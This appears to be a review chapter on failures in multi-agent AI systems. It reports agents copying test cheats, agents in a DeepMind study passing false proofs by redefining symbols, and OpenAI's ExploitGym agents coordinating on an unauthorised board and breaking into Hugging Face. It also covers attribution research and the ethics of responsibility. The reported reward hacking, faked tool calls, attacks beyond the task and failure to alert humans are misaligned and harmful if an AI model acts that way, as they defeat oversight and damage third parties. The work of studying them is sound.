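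| One warning in the team chat | None | 64% | 21% |
| Two warnings in the team chat | None | 76% | 3% |
| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256 | None | 30% | 12% |

Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled "accepted".

Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. In the laboratory, the order log could list split orders as "paid" and reserve "approved" for orders that software has checked against the manager's limit.

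All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the experiments started with a planted cheat. The experiments show how readily agents copy cheating in that situation, but not how often an agent is the first to cheat in ordinary work.

### A hundred agents and an unread complaint line

In a Google DeepMind study by Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), the first cheating arose without anyone planting it. The researchers gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents could use a public board, direct messages and a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library for the others to study.

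The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them found that it could make a conjecture trivially true by changing the meaning of its symbols. The grader accepted the result, and the false proof went into the library. Other agents opened it to learn good technique and found the trick. Within 28 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Only 14% of the agents cheated. Nine percent dismissed the rule against cheating from the start, and 5% refused at first but changed their minds. The system prompt included a threat to reject any cheating, and one agent concluded from the others' success that this threat "now appears to be a bluff". Each problem also closed to the other agents once one agent's proof was accepted, so honest agents were running out of problems.

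Another 24% of the agents warned others or protested. One checked the library and told three others that the proofs were fake. Another confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. Some organised a boycott or asked the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. The other 62% never noticed the cheating.

The warnings failed because nobody who could act on them read them in time. The agents sent complaints to a feedback address that they thought reached the organisers, but the researchers read the messages only after the run. Vaid notes that the agents had no tools to stop the spread themselves. They also gave their warnings after the grader had accepted the first false proofs, and in Vaid's experiments warnings did little after that point.

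Paglieri and colleagues argue that fixing graders one flaw at a time favours the cheaters, who can keep looking for new ones. They propose that groups of agents have rules and graduated penalties, like those the economist Elinor Ostrom studied in communities that share fisheries or pastures. They also warn against simply cutting off communication, because the library that spread the trick also let honest agents discover it. But discovering it saved none of the problems. To save any, at least one honest agent would have needed the power to suspend a proof or reach a person who could.

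The Next Web reports that the cheating recurred in independent runs, but not how often.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

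Agents had already found a way around that separation during training. OpenAI's technical report describes how, on 12 May, one agent left a note in a shared store of software packages asking other agents for a missing file. The notes grew into a message board, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Heavy traffic from agents crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The people leading the response to the crash did not know how significant the board was.

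The rest of this account comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | An agent stuck on an impossible task starts a new board and asks for help. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages. |
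| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face logins and shares them on the board. |
| 11 | Hundreds of agents turn to Hugging Face, and some gain the ability to run commands on its servers. |
| 12 | Many agents stop at the same moment, for a reason METR could not establish. |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses that it has had a security incident. |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity. Agents have by now taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. |
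| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, informs Hugging Face and starts to contain them. |
| 21 | OpenAI makes its role public. |

About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the attack became serious and six days after Hugging Face stopped it.

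The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the grader would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

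The agents using the board became loosely organised. According to METR, one agent issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Agents set up mailboxes, divided the attack into areas and agreed on words for pausing or vetoing one another's actions. They also got in one another's way and ignored some requests to pause.

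Some agents gave up their own tasks for the group. One agent still had a large budget, but others urged it to end its run early so they could learn how the grader worked, and it agreed. METR concludes that the group reached some results that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone, because some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task.

### Why so many agents joined

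OpenAI identifies four patterns that contributed to the incident:

- *Reward hacking.* The agents looked for ways to pass without doing the task. In one training run behind the main model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common, and some of them earned rewards.
- *Persistence on seemingly impossible tasks.* No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to use it.
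- *Unauthorised communication.* OpenAI trains its models to work with subagents through an official tool, and believes that they extended this habit to channels of their own.
- *Adopting one another's goals.* One agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on.

A single agent can cheat or persist too long, but the last two patterns can occur only when there are other agents. They explain how a few discoveries led to an attack by hundreds of agents.

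Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. These agents may have been unusually easy to persuade, so the figure doesn't show how many of OpenAI's agents overall would have joined. They came from a pool of tens of thousands, and Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

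METR used AI to classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour, allowing for several motives per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other runs, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Only 25 had been given the work by another agent or had taken it on as part of a division of labour. Most were therefore pursuing an aim they shared with the group rather than following orders.

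Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Other agents' behaviour made a known violation seem permissible, as the accepted cheats did in Vaid's experiments.

A few agents refused to take part, and objections sometimes worked. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the plan as manipulation, and the first agent dropped it. But METR found no agent that alerted a person and only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. Some raised concerns on the board instead, although agents were using the board to organise the attack.

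OpenAI says it now trains models to distrust unauthorised instructions and rewards them for stopping safely when a task is broken, but it has not yet shown how well either method works in a large group of agents. An official way to report problems would address another cause, but DeepMind's case shows that someone must also read the reports.

### How unusual the conditions were

OpenAI had turned off several safeguards to measure what the models could do. In its preliminary tests, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from the incident.

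The impossible tasks gave agents an unusually strong reason to look for another way to pass. About 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but without some of its usual protections.

Anthropic's models have also coordinated without permission. Anderson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. Anderson considers that case less serious.

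Some of METR's findings are also uncertain. Its team had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These reading agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR found no sign that the reading agents lied, but could not rule it out. The classification of motives depends more on their judgement than the counts of agents and messages do.

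OpenAI set the period that METR could examine and was able to remove non-public information from the report. METR says it mentioned every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

### Do groups of agents become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that groups of agents acting without permission will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. The argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on how such groups could indirectly lead to AI taking control from people. It has three parts:

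- An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it has more reason to recruit others.
- If agents in a group occasionally pick up new goals, the ambitious ones make them seek more influence and therefore spread further.
- When people shut groups down, the most persistent and best hidden ones survive.

Anderson concedes that the Hugging Face incident is mixed evidence. The agents started looking for help when they were stuck, as the first part of the argument predicts, but their goals were modest. An agent can get stuck on a broken test even if its only goal is to pass it, so needing help is not good evidence of ambitious goals.

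The incident also gives little support to the idea that goals become more ambitious within a group. The agents' methods escalated from asking for hints to breaking into another company, and some began to collect logins and access that might be useful to the group later. But their main purpose throughout the period METR studied was still to pass ExploitGym. A group can do serious damage even when its goal is narrow.

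The board's return after OpenAI erased it fits the third part of the argument, but training could also explain it. OpenAI reports that it had trained the main model while the earlier board was in use, and that serious forms of unauthorised communication increased during one of the training runs that produced the model. New agents could have rebuilt the board because their model had learned the habit, even if no group or goal had survived. This may be harder to prevent, because deleting the messages would not remove the habit.

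A goal keeps spreading only if each agent that adopts it persuades more than one other on average, so more recruiting is also not enough by itself. If each agent with an ambitious goal asks ten others and only 8% agree, it recruits an average of 0.8 agents, and the goal dies out. A modest goal that 30% of agents accept needs only four requests per agent to spread. Ambition helps a goal spread only if the extra requests outweigh any extra refusals. Anderson acknowledges that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread more easily after accounting for the number of attempts.

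Researchers also disagree about how hard it is to stop such spread. In *Mind viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied ideas that propagate themselves among agents. Anderson reports that they found the risk easy to reduce at present, and suggests this may partly be because ideas that would spread in a real group are hard to invent. In Vaid's experiments, two early warnings almost eliminated cheating, but when a single warning came after the system had accepted a cheat, most agents still cheated. How easy the spread is to stop therefore depends on when someone intervenes, and at OpenAI nobody intervened until the attack was over.

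## Finding which agent caused a failure

After a failure, a company needs to know which agents caused it, both to repair the system and to settle who should pay. Attribution means establishing which agents, and which principals behind them, caused an outcome. Three obstacles can prevent it:

- *The record is incomplete.* If the log contains the payment agent's payments but not its instructions, nobody can tell whether it ignored the spending limit or never had the right one.
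- *The decisive step is hard to recognise.* The log contains everything, but the mistake is one step among hundreds, and many later steps repeat it.
- *There was no decisive step.* The harm came from several steps together, which is known as diffuse causation.

In the laboratory purchase, it is hard to name a single cause even with a perfect record of only five agents.

### Three definitions of cause

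The laboratory meant to spend at most 20,000 pounds but paid for three orders of 19,000 pounds each. Under the *but-for test*, a step caused the overspending if the laboratory would not have overspent without it. If any one order had not been placed, the laboratory would still have spent 38,000 pounds. No single order therefore counts as a cause under the test, even though the three together account for all the spending.

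Two other steps do pass the but-for test. If the orchestrator had divided the 20,000 pounds among the buying agents, their combined orders could not have exceeded it. If the payment agent had kept a running total, it would have refused the second and third orders. An engineer can use the test to find single changes that would have prevented the failure, but it also picks out steps nobody would want to change, such as the laboratory's decision to buy reagents at all.

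Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined the *degree of responsibility* in 2004 to cover cases where no single event is decisive. A step's degree of responsibility is 1 / (k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes after which the step would pass the but-for test. For each order, k is 1, because cancelling one of the other orders leaves a total of 38,000 pounds, and cancelling this one as well would bring the total below the limit. Each order therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The degree measures how close a step came to being decisive, not its share of the blame, so the three orders' degrees can add up to 1.5.

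The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a total into shares, as when people split a bill. The calculation covers every sequence in which the three orders could arrive and assigns the overspending in each to the order that breaks the limit, which is always the second to arrive. Each order comes second in a third of the sequences, so each receives 1/3 of the overspending.

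The shares depend on which steps are counted. Adding the orchestrator's instruction and the payment agent's check to the three orders gives five steps, which can be arranged in 120 sequences. Overspending requires a faulty instruction, a faulty check and at least two orders. The instruction completes this combination in 42 sequences, the check in another 42, and each order in 12.

| Step | Passes the but-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value, orders only | Shapley value, all five steps |
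|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each order | No | 1/2 | 1/3 | 10% |
| Orchestrator's instruction | Yes | 1 | Not counted | 35% |
| Payment agent's check | Yes | 1 | Not counted | 35% |

None of these definitions depends on whether a step was wrong. The buying agents kept to the limit they received, but their orders still get a share.

### How well models find the faulty step

Research on automatic attribution grew quickly after the release of the Who&When benchmark. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Most of the systems had to answer questions by searching the web or reading files. Three experts labelled the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The labelling took them 84 hours in total, and they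 were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to find the same errors. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, while the best method for naming the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time. On logs of more than 90 steps, accuracy in naming the exact step fell to almost zero.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on Who&When logs without any special method. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52.4% of the short logs, which average 9 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the long logs, which average 29 steps, and Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of them. The percentages for long logs fit a test set of only 28, in which case 39.3% would be 11 logs.

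Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the exact step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers identified it in at most 14.3%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models contain information about the error that does not appear in their answers. But the classifiers were trained on labelled logs and may partly have learned where the labels usually fall. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confound in such tests.

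The best overall result on Who&When comes from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which uses a model to map which steps used which earlier results, mark suspicious steps and follow their effects forward. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of successful films at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings but overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*. The wrong number first appeared at step 19, which gave the answer as five shared films instead of six, but the method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. Across all 184 runs, it named the right agent 72.3% of the time and the exact step 52.7% of the time. The step it named was within three steps of the error 71.7% of the time.

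### Why planted errors can mislead

Labelling real failures is slow, so researchers also plant errors whose location they know. Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 runs with planted errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers added one error to each successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed.

High scores on planted errors may not carry over to natural failures. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a program to rank steps by their words and letter patterns. It found the exact step in 90.9% of runs with planted errors, but in only 27.1% of natural failures from another benchmark. Part of the drop may come from having fewer examples to learn from (218 natural failures, compared with 6,257 runs with planted errors).

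Planted errors can also leave traces that make them easy to find. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) used a classifier that read each step alone, so it could not notice when a step contradicted an earlier one. It still found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps in two of the systems in Who&When Pro. In one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error in 310 of 311 runs, so choosing the last step with reasoning almost always identified the error.

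Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points, but they had found fewer than 60% of the errors before the change. The 52.7% on Who&When is therefore a better guide to what a company can expect from real failures. That accuracy is high enough to suggest where to start reading a log, but too low to establish which agent was at fault.

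Errors of omission are particularly hard to locate. *VERSE* (2026) reports a test on 1,354 runs with planted faults, in which a supervising model identified the exact step 36.9% of the time. When the fault was a deleted edit, the model identified the exact step only 4.4% of the time, but it was within one step 87.8% of the time. It usually picked the message just after the missing edit.

An error can also surface well after it begins. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) distinguishes between a fault's origin, its activation, the first visible deviation, later symptoms and the final failure. If a buying agent misreads a pack size, the misreading is the origin and the order based on it is the activation. The first visible deviation may be the supplier's confirmation, and a later symptom may be an experiment that runs out of reagent. A developer who starts from the failed experiment has to trace the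 error back through these stages to the misreading.

### Missing inputs and disputed labels

Some of the poor results on Who&When arise because its logs record what agents wrote but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of Who&When's failures from such logs. They collected 220 failures with full records of inputs, tool calls and settings. An investigating agent found the exact step that caused the failure in 30% of cases with the full records and 17% with outputs alone. Its accuracy in naming the responsible agent fell less, from 66% to 54%.

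Chen and colleagues also define the decisive step differently from Who&When. If an agent whose job is to catch a mistake misses it, they attribute the failure to that agent. In the laboratory purchase, that is the payment agent, which was supposed to enforce the limit. Under Who&When's definition, it is the orchestrator, whose instruction was the earliest step that could have prevented the overspending. An investigator's answer for the same log could therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

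Experts also disagree when they share a definition. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts were asked to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. All three marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one had marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one example, an expert considered it an error to start with code because they expected the agents to search the web first, while another expert accepted it.

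How much experts agree depends on what they are asked. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked three annotators to identify only the earliest mistake responsible for the failure in each run. Their agreement was 0.91 for one set of tasks and 0.67 for longer programming tasks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts can often agree on the main mistake while disagreeing about what else contributed. For unclear cases, In and colleagues recommend combining answers from models made by different companies into a ranked list of suspect steps. In their tests, such lists matched the experts' rankings better than three answers from any one of the models.

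Repair experiments give another kind of evidence about how often a single step is decisive. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) tried up to three corrections for each suspect step in 1,299 failed runs by single agents. Changing one step turned 555 of the failures (42.7%) into successes. The rest may have had no decisive step, or the right correction may not have been among those tried. The 42.7% could also be too high, because in three of the four sets of tasks a model predicted the result of the correction instead of running it.

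### Replaying a run with one step changed

Replay tests a suspected cause directly. An engineer restores the system to its state just before the suspected step, changes that step and lets the agents continue. If the failure disappears, the step passes the but-for test.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The decision caused the failure, although the refund command that carried it out one step later looks like the cause. Making the decision again can change the outcome, but rewriting the confirmation can't, because the refund has already been issued by then.

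One replay proves little, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. Suppose a run fails 60% of the time when replayed unchanged and 40% of the time with one step corrected. With 20 replays of each version, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 30 points, so it could be due to chance. With 100 replays of each, the margin falls to about 14 points. Testing every step of a 50-step run this way takes about 5,000 replays.

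Replaying an early step also replays everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem important because the agent gets a second chance at the decision that mattered. Shah therefore chooses the latest step where making the decision again still changes the outcome. This finds one decisive step, but it fails when two steps cause harm only together. In the laboratory purchase, replays without one of the orders would clear all three buying agents. An engineer would have to change steps in pairs, and a 50-step run has 1,225 pairs. Shah's software instead estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations. In an artificial example where two steps were equally responsible, it gave them values of 0.44 and 0.45.

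Restoring the earlier state exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated environment at 24 points and compared restored copies with the original run. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed all the differences.

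That test used no language model. Models running on a vendor's servers add variation the customer cannot control. Shah explains that their output can change even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because the servers group requests differently each time.

The outside world also changes. By the time of a replay, the suppliers in the laboratory purchase may have changed their prices, and vendor B may have updated its agents. The replay would need simulated suppliers and a simulated bank, or it would place real orders. If the error has already had effects, the replay must correct those as well as the agent's record. If it deletes an order from the log but leaves the 19,000 pounds missing from the account, it tests a situation that could never have occurred.

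For these reasons, replay has so far improved attribution only modestly. When Chen and colleagues let their investigating agent rerun parts of the failed runs, its accuracy at identifying the exact step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. *CARE* (2026) describes a working customer-service system that uses replay more cautiously. Where possible, the system replays a failure several times, changing only the model, the instructions or the tools each time. If that does not isolate the cause, it records the failure as "multi-cause or unknown".

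### What one large investigation cost

Finding which agent caused a failure becomes much more expensive when hundreds of agents are involved. In six days at OpenAI, METR's team of three used roughly $400,000 in model credits to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, or about $300 for each of some 1,300 transcripts. The agents that read the transcripts for the team produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the team could only partly check.

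Most transcripts still lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because resets of its working environment had erased it. Individual actions had no timestamps, so METR had to reconstruct when they happened. METR traced a sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated from this that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

Agents had also faked tool calls in more than 7% of the transcripts as part of their effort to fool the grader. In these cases, the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. One command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but more careful fakes would have been harder to detect.

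Even the agents' names caused confusion. METR at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of one of the agents' projects, and learned only on its third visit that PHASEONE was an agent and one of the main organisers on the message board.

METR also could not query the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the attack. METR therefore could not test whether an agent would have acted differently if it had read a different message.

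### Records that would help

Better records would remove much of this work. The table lists what a composite system could record and what each record would show about the laboratory purchase.

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| The full text that each agent sent and received at every handoff | Whether the orchestrator dropped the words "in total" |
| An identity for each running agent, not just for each design | Which of vendor B's three buying agents placed which order |
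| The principal and the delegation chain behind each action | That all three orders drew on the same 20,000 pounds |
| The model version, instructions and permissions in use | Whether an update had changed the payment agent's check |
| The time of each action and the tool's actual response | Whether the first payment had gone through before the second |

Software that the agents cannot alter should write these records, since an agent that controls its own log can fake it. The records of vendors A, B and C must also share an identifier for the laboratory's purchase. Without one, each vendor's log could look normal, and nobody could tell that the orders belonged to one budget.

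Some of the necessary standards already exist. Trace Context, a W3C web standard, passes an identifier from one service to the next so that engineers can match logs across services. Under OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, a digital permission can identify both a user and the program acting for that user, along with earlier programs in the chain. Neither standard was designed for agents that choose their partners as they work.

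Standards for AI agents are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards. Its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper inviting comments on a possible project on how to identify agents, link them to the people they act for and log what they do. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other safeguards depend on.

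### What complete records would expose

Complete logs would contain a lot of information that people want to keep private. An insurer's logs include its customers' claims and bank details. The laboratory's logs would reveal its research plans, and suppliers who saw them could learn how much it was willing to pay. Linking every agent to its principal would also let others track what that person or company does across many services. Combining the logs could reveal still more, as it did with John's purchases and insurance claims.

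Vendors have secrets too, including their agents' instructions and reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public version to protect its intellectual property. METR therefore had to paraphrase others, and readers outside OpenAI cannot check those paraphrases against the originals.

As a compromise, each company could keep its own logs and give the others only a fingerprint of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the logs. After a failure, an independent investigator could read the relevant part of the logs and check it against the fingerprint. The laboratory could deal with suppliers under a pseudonym that only a trusted identity service could trace.

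A fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed a log since the company made the fingerprint. It would not have distinguished the faked tool calls from the real ones. Companies would also have to decide how long to keep the logs. Deleting them after a month would protect customers but also destroy the evidence of failures that develop slowly, such as the early purchase that tied the laboratory to the worse test kit for two years.

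## Moral responsibility when many people and agents contribute

Even if complete records showed what every agent and person did in the laboratory purchase, people could still disagree about who was to blame. Blame depends on what people knew, what they could have done, and what others could fairly expect of them.

### Causing harm, being to blame and having to answer for it

"Responsible" can mean that someone caused a harm, is to blame for it, or has to answer for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook edited by Nathalie Smuha, describes a scientist who drops a glass tube of poison and kills several colleagues. She caused the deaths whether she dropped the tube on purpose or stumbled because a fly flew into her eye, but she is to blame only if she did it on purpose.

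People are accountable for a harm when someone is entitled to demand an explanation from them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a "forum", such as an oversight committee, that can question the actor, judge the answers and sometimes impose a penalty. An actor can be accountable without being at fault. For example, the head of a laboratory may have to explain an overspend to the laboratory's funder even if a vendor's mistake caused it.

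### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. The usual responses were to blame whoever was in charge or to blame everyone collectively. Thompson rejected both and argued for judging each person by what they caused and whether they acted freely and knowingly.

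The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted a warning light for the captain. According to the chapter in Smuha's handbook, several people were to blame. It is hard to work out how much blame each deserves.

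Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects two excuses that are common in large organisations:

- *"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have."* If this excuses one person, it excuses each of the others in turn, and nobody is left to blame. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of the other acts that were enough to produce the harm. By this standard, vendor B could not excuse one of the three orders by pointing to the other two.
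- *"I didn't know."* An executive need not have foreseen a particular mistake. It is enough that they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

Thompson concedes that a problem remains even without these excuses, because the harm is often far greater than the faults of all the individuals combined.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She found it at four levels: companies in which nobody makes all the decisions, programs assembled from different teams' modules, systems that depend on other systems, and the hardware underneath. She described three other barriers to accountability. Developers dismiss errors as inevitable "bugs", people blame the computer, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them.

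Nissenbaum also co-wrote the 2022 paper, which adds the reuse of general-purpose models. One company trains a model for many purposes, and another uses it for a purpose that the first never examined, so each part of a system can itself be the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical problem that researchers can solve. Automatic attribution has low accuracy on real failures, which suggests that researchers have not yet solved the problem for composite systems.

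### The responsibility gap

With many hands, there may be too many people to blame. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that with machines that learn, there may be nobody. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose otherwise.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control everything it does.
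3. For some of the machine's acts, it is therefore unfair to hold any of them responsible.

An ordinary machine's operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so an operator who uses it as described takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias contrasts this with a lift system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since the sale, and that any system that learns by trial and error will make some errors.

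Most language models do not change while in use, so they differ from the learning machines Matthias had in mind. But an agent's behaviour also depends on messages, files and web pages that its developer has never seen, which makes the second premise plausible for agents too.

A composite system strengthens the argument in two ways. If the orchestrator selects the other agents while it runs, no person has chosen that combination. Each contributor can also reasonably expect someone else to check the result. For example, vendor A may assume the payment agent enforces the total budget, while vendor C may assume the orchestrator has already divided it. The laboratory may rely on both, in which case nobody checks the total.

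Giving two agents the same duty can make a system safer. *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) points out that if only one agent can update a record, no other agent can correct its failure. The paper specifies that the agents must be coordinated. Otherwise, each agent has a reason to leave the work to the other.

### Blame for taking the risk

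The most direct reply to Matthias is that people chose to use the machine. The chapter in Smuha's handbook compares them to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but knew that one was possible and drove anyway. Similarly, the owner of a self-driving car cannot predict when it will crash, but knows, or should have found out, that such cars can hit cyclists.

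The strength of this reply depends on how specific the foresight must be. If knowing that something might go wrong is enough, people are to blame for almost anything their agents do. If they must foresee the particular act, the responsibility gap returns. The chapter takes a middle position, requiring that people be able to foresee the kind of accident, and accepts that a gap may remain when they cannot. OpenAI's staff knew before the attack on Hugging Face that agents were using an unauthorised message board. They could therefore have expected more rule-breaking, but it is debatable whether they should have expected hundreds of agents to break into another company.

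Matthias could also answer that the reply addresses a different question. He accepts that a manufacturer may be to blame for selling lifts without a proper warning about their dangers, but he separates this from blame for what one lift did. The driver with epilepsy is likewise to blame for taking a risk. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether that also makes the driver to blame for the cyclist's injury, which is a question of moral luck, since another driver might take the same risk and hurt nobody.

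A gap might also matter less than Matthias feared. Blame helps to prevent further harm and shows respect for the victim, but the chapter argues that neither purpose always requires blame. A programmer can fix a bug without anyone being punished, and a funeral can honour a person whose death was nobody's fault. The argument is less convincing when the people who could fix the system have no reason to do so unless someone holds them responsible.

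### Blaming the group

Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can itself be responsible. To be responsible, it must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes. Their case rests partly on the fact that a group can reach a decision none of its members supports.

Suppose three managers at the laboratory agree to let agents pay without review only if three conditions are met. They vote on each condition separately.

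| | Are the agents reliable? | Does the payment check work? | Could we recover a loss? | Let the agents pay without review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manager 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the agreed rule |

Suppose a laboratory's three managers all think a plan is unsafe, but their voting rule leads the laboratory to adopt it. Pettit uses the term "problem of no hands" for cases in which a group is responsible but none of its members is. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) reply that it is too quick to conclude that no member is responsible, and that such conclusions come mainly from the method used to reach them. Each manager accepted the voting rule and could have objected on seeing the result, so it is not obvious that all three are blameless.

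Thompson objects on practical grounds to blaming only the organisation, because this treats careful and careless members alike and the penalty still falls on individuals. Pettit partly agrees, since he would also hold individuals responsible for any harm they could have refused to do.

Group responsibility fits a composite system best when one organisation governs all of it. The laboratory and its three vendors have no shared decision-making procedure, so by List and Pettit's conditions they are four separate agents. If the harm came only from how their products interacted, there is no single group to blame.

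### Responsibility without fault

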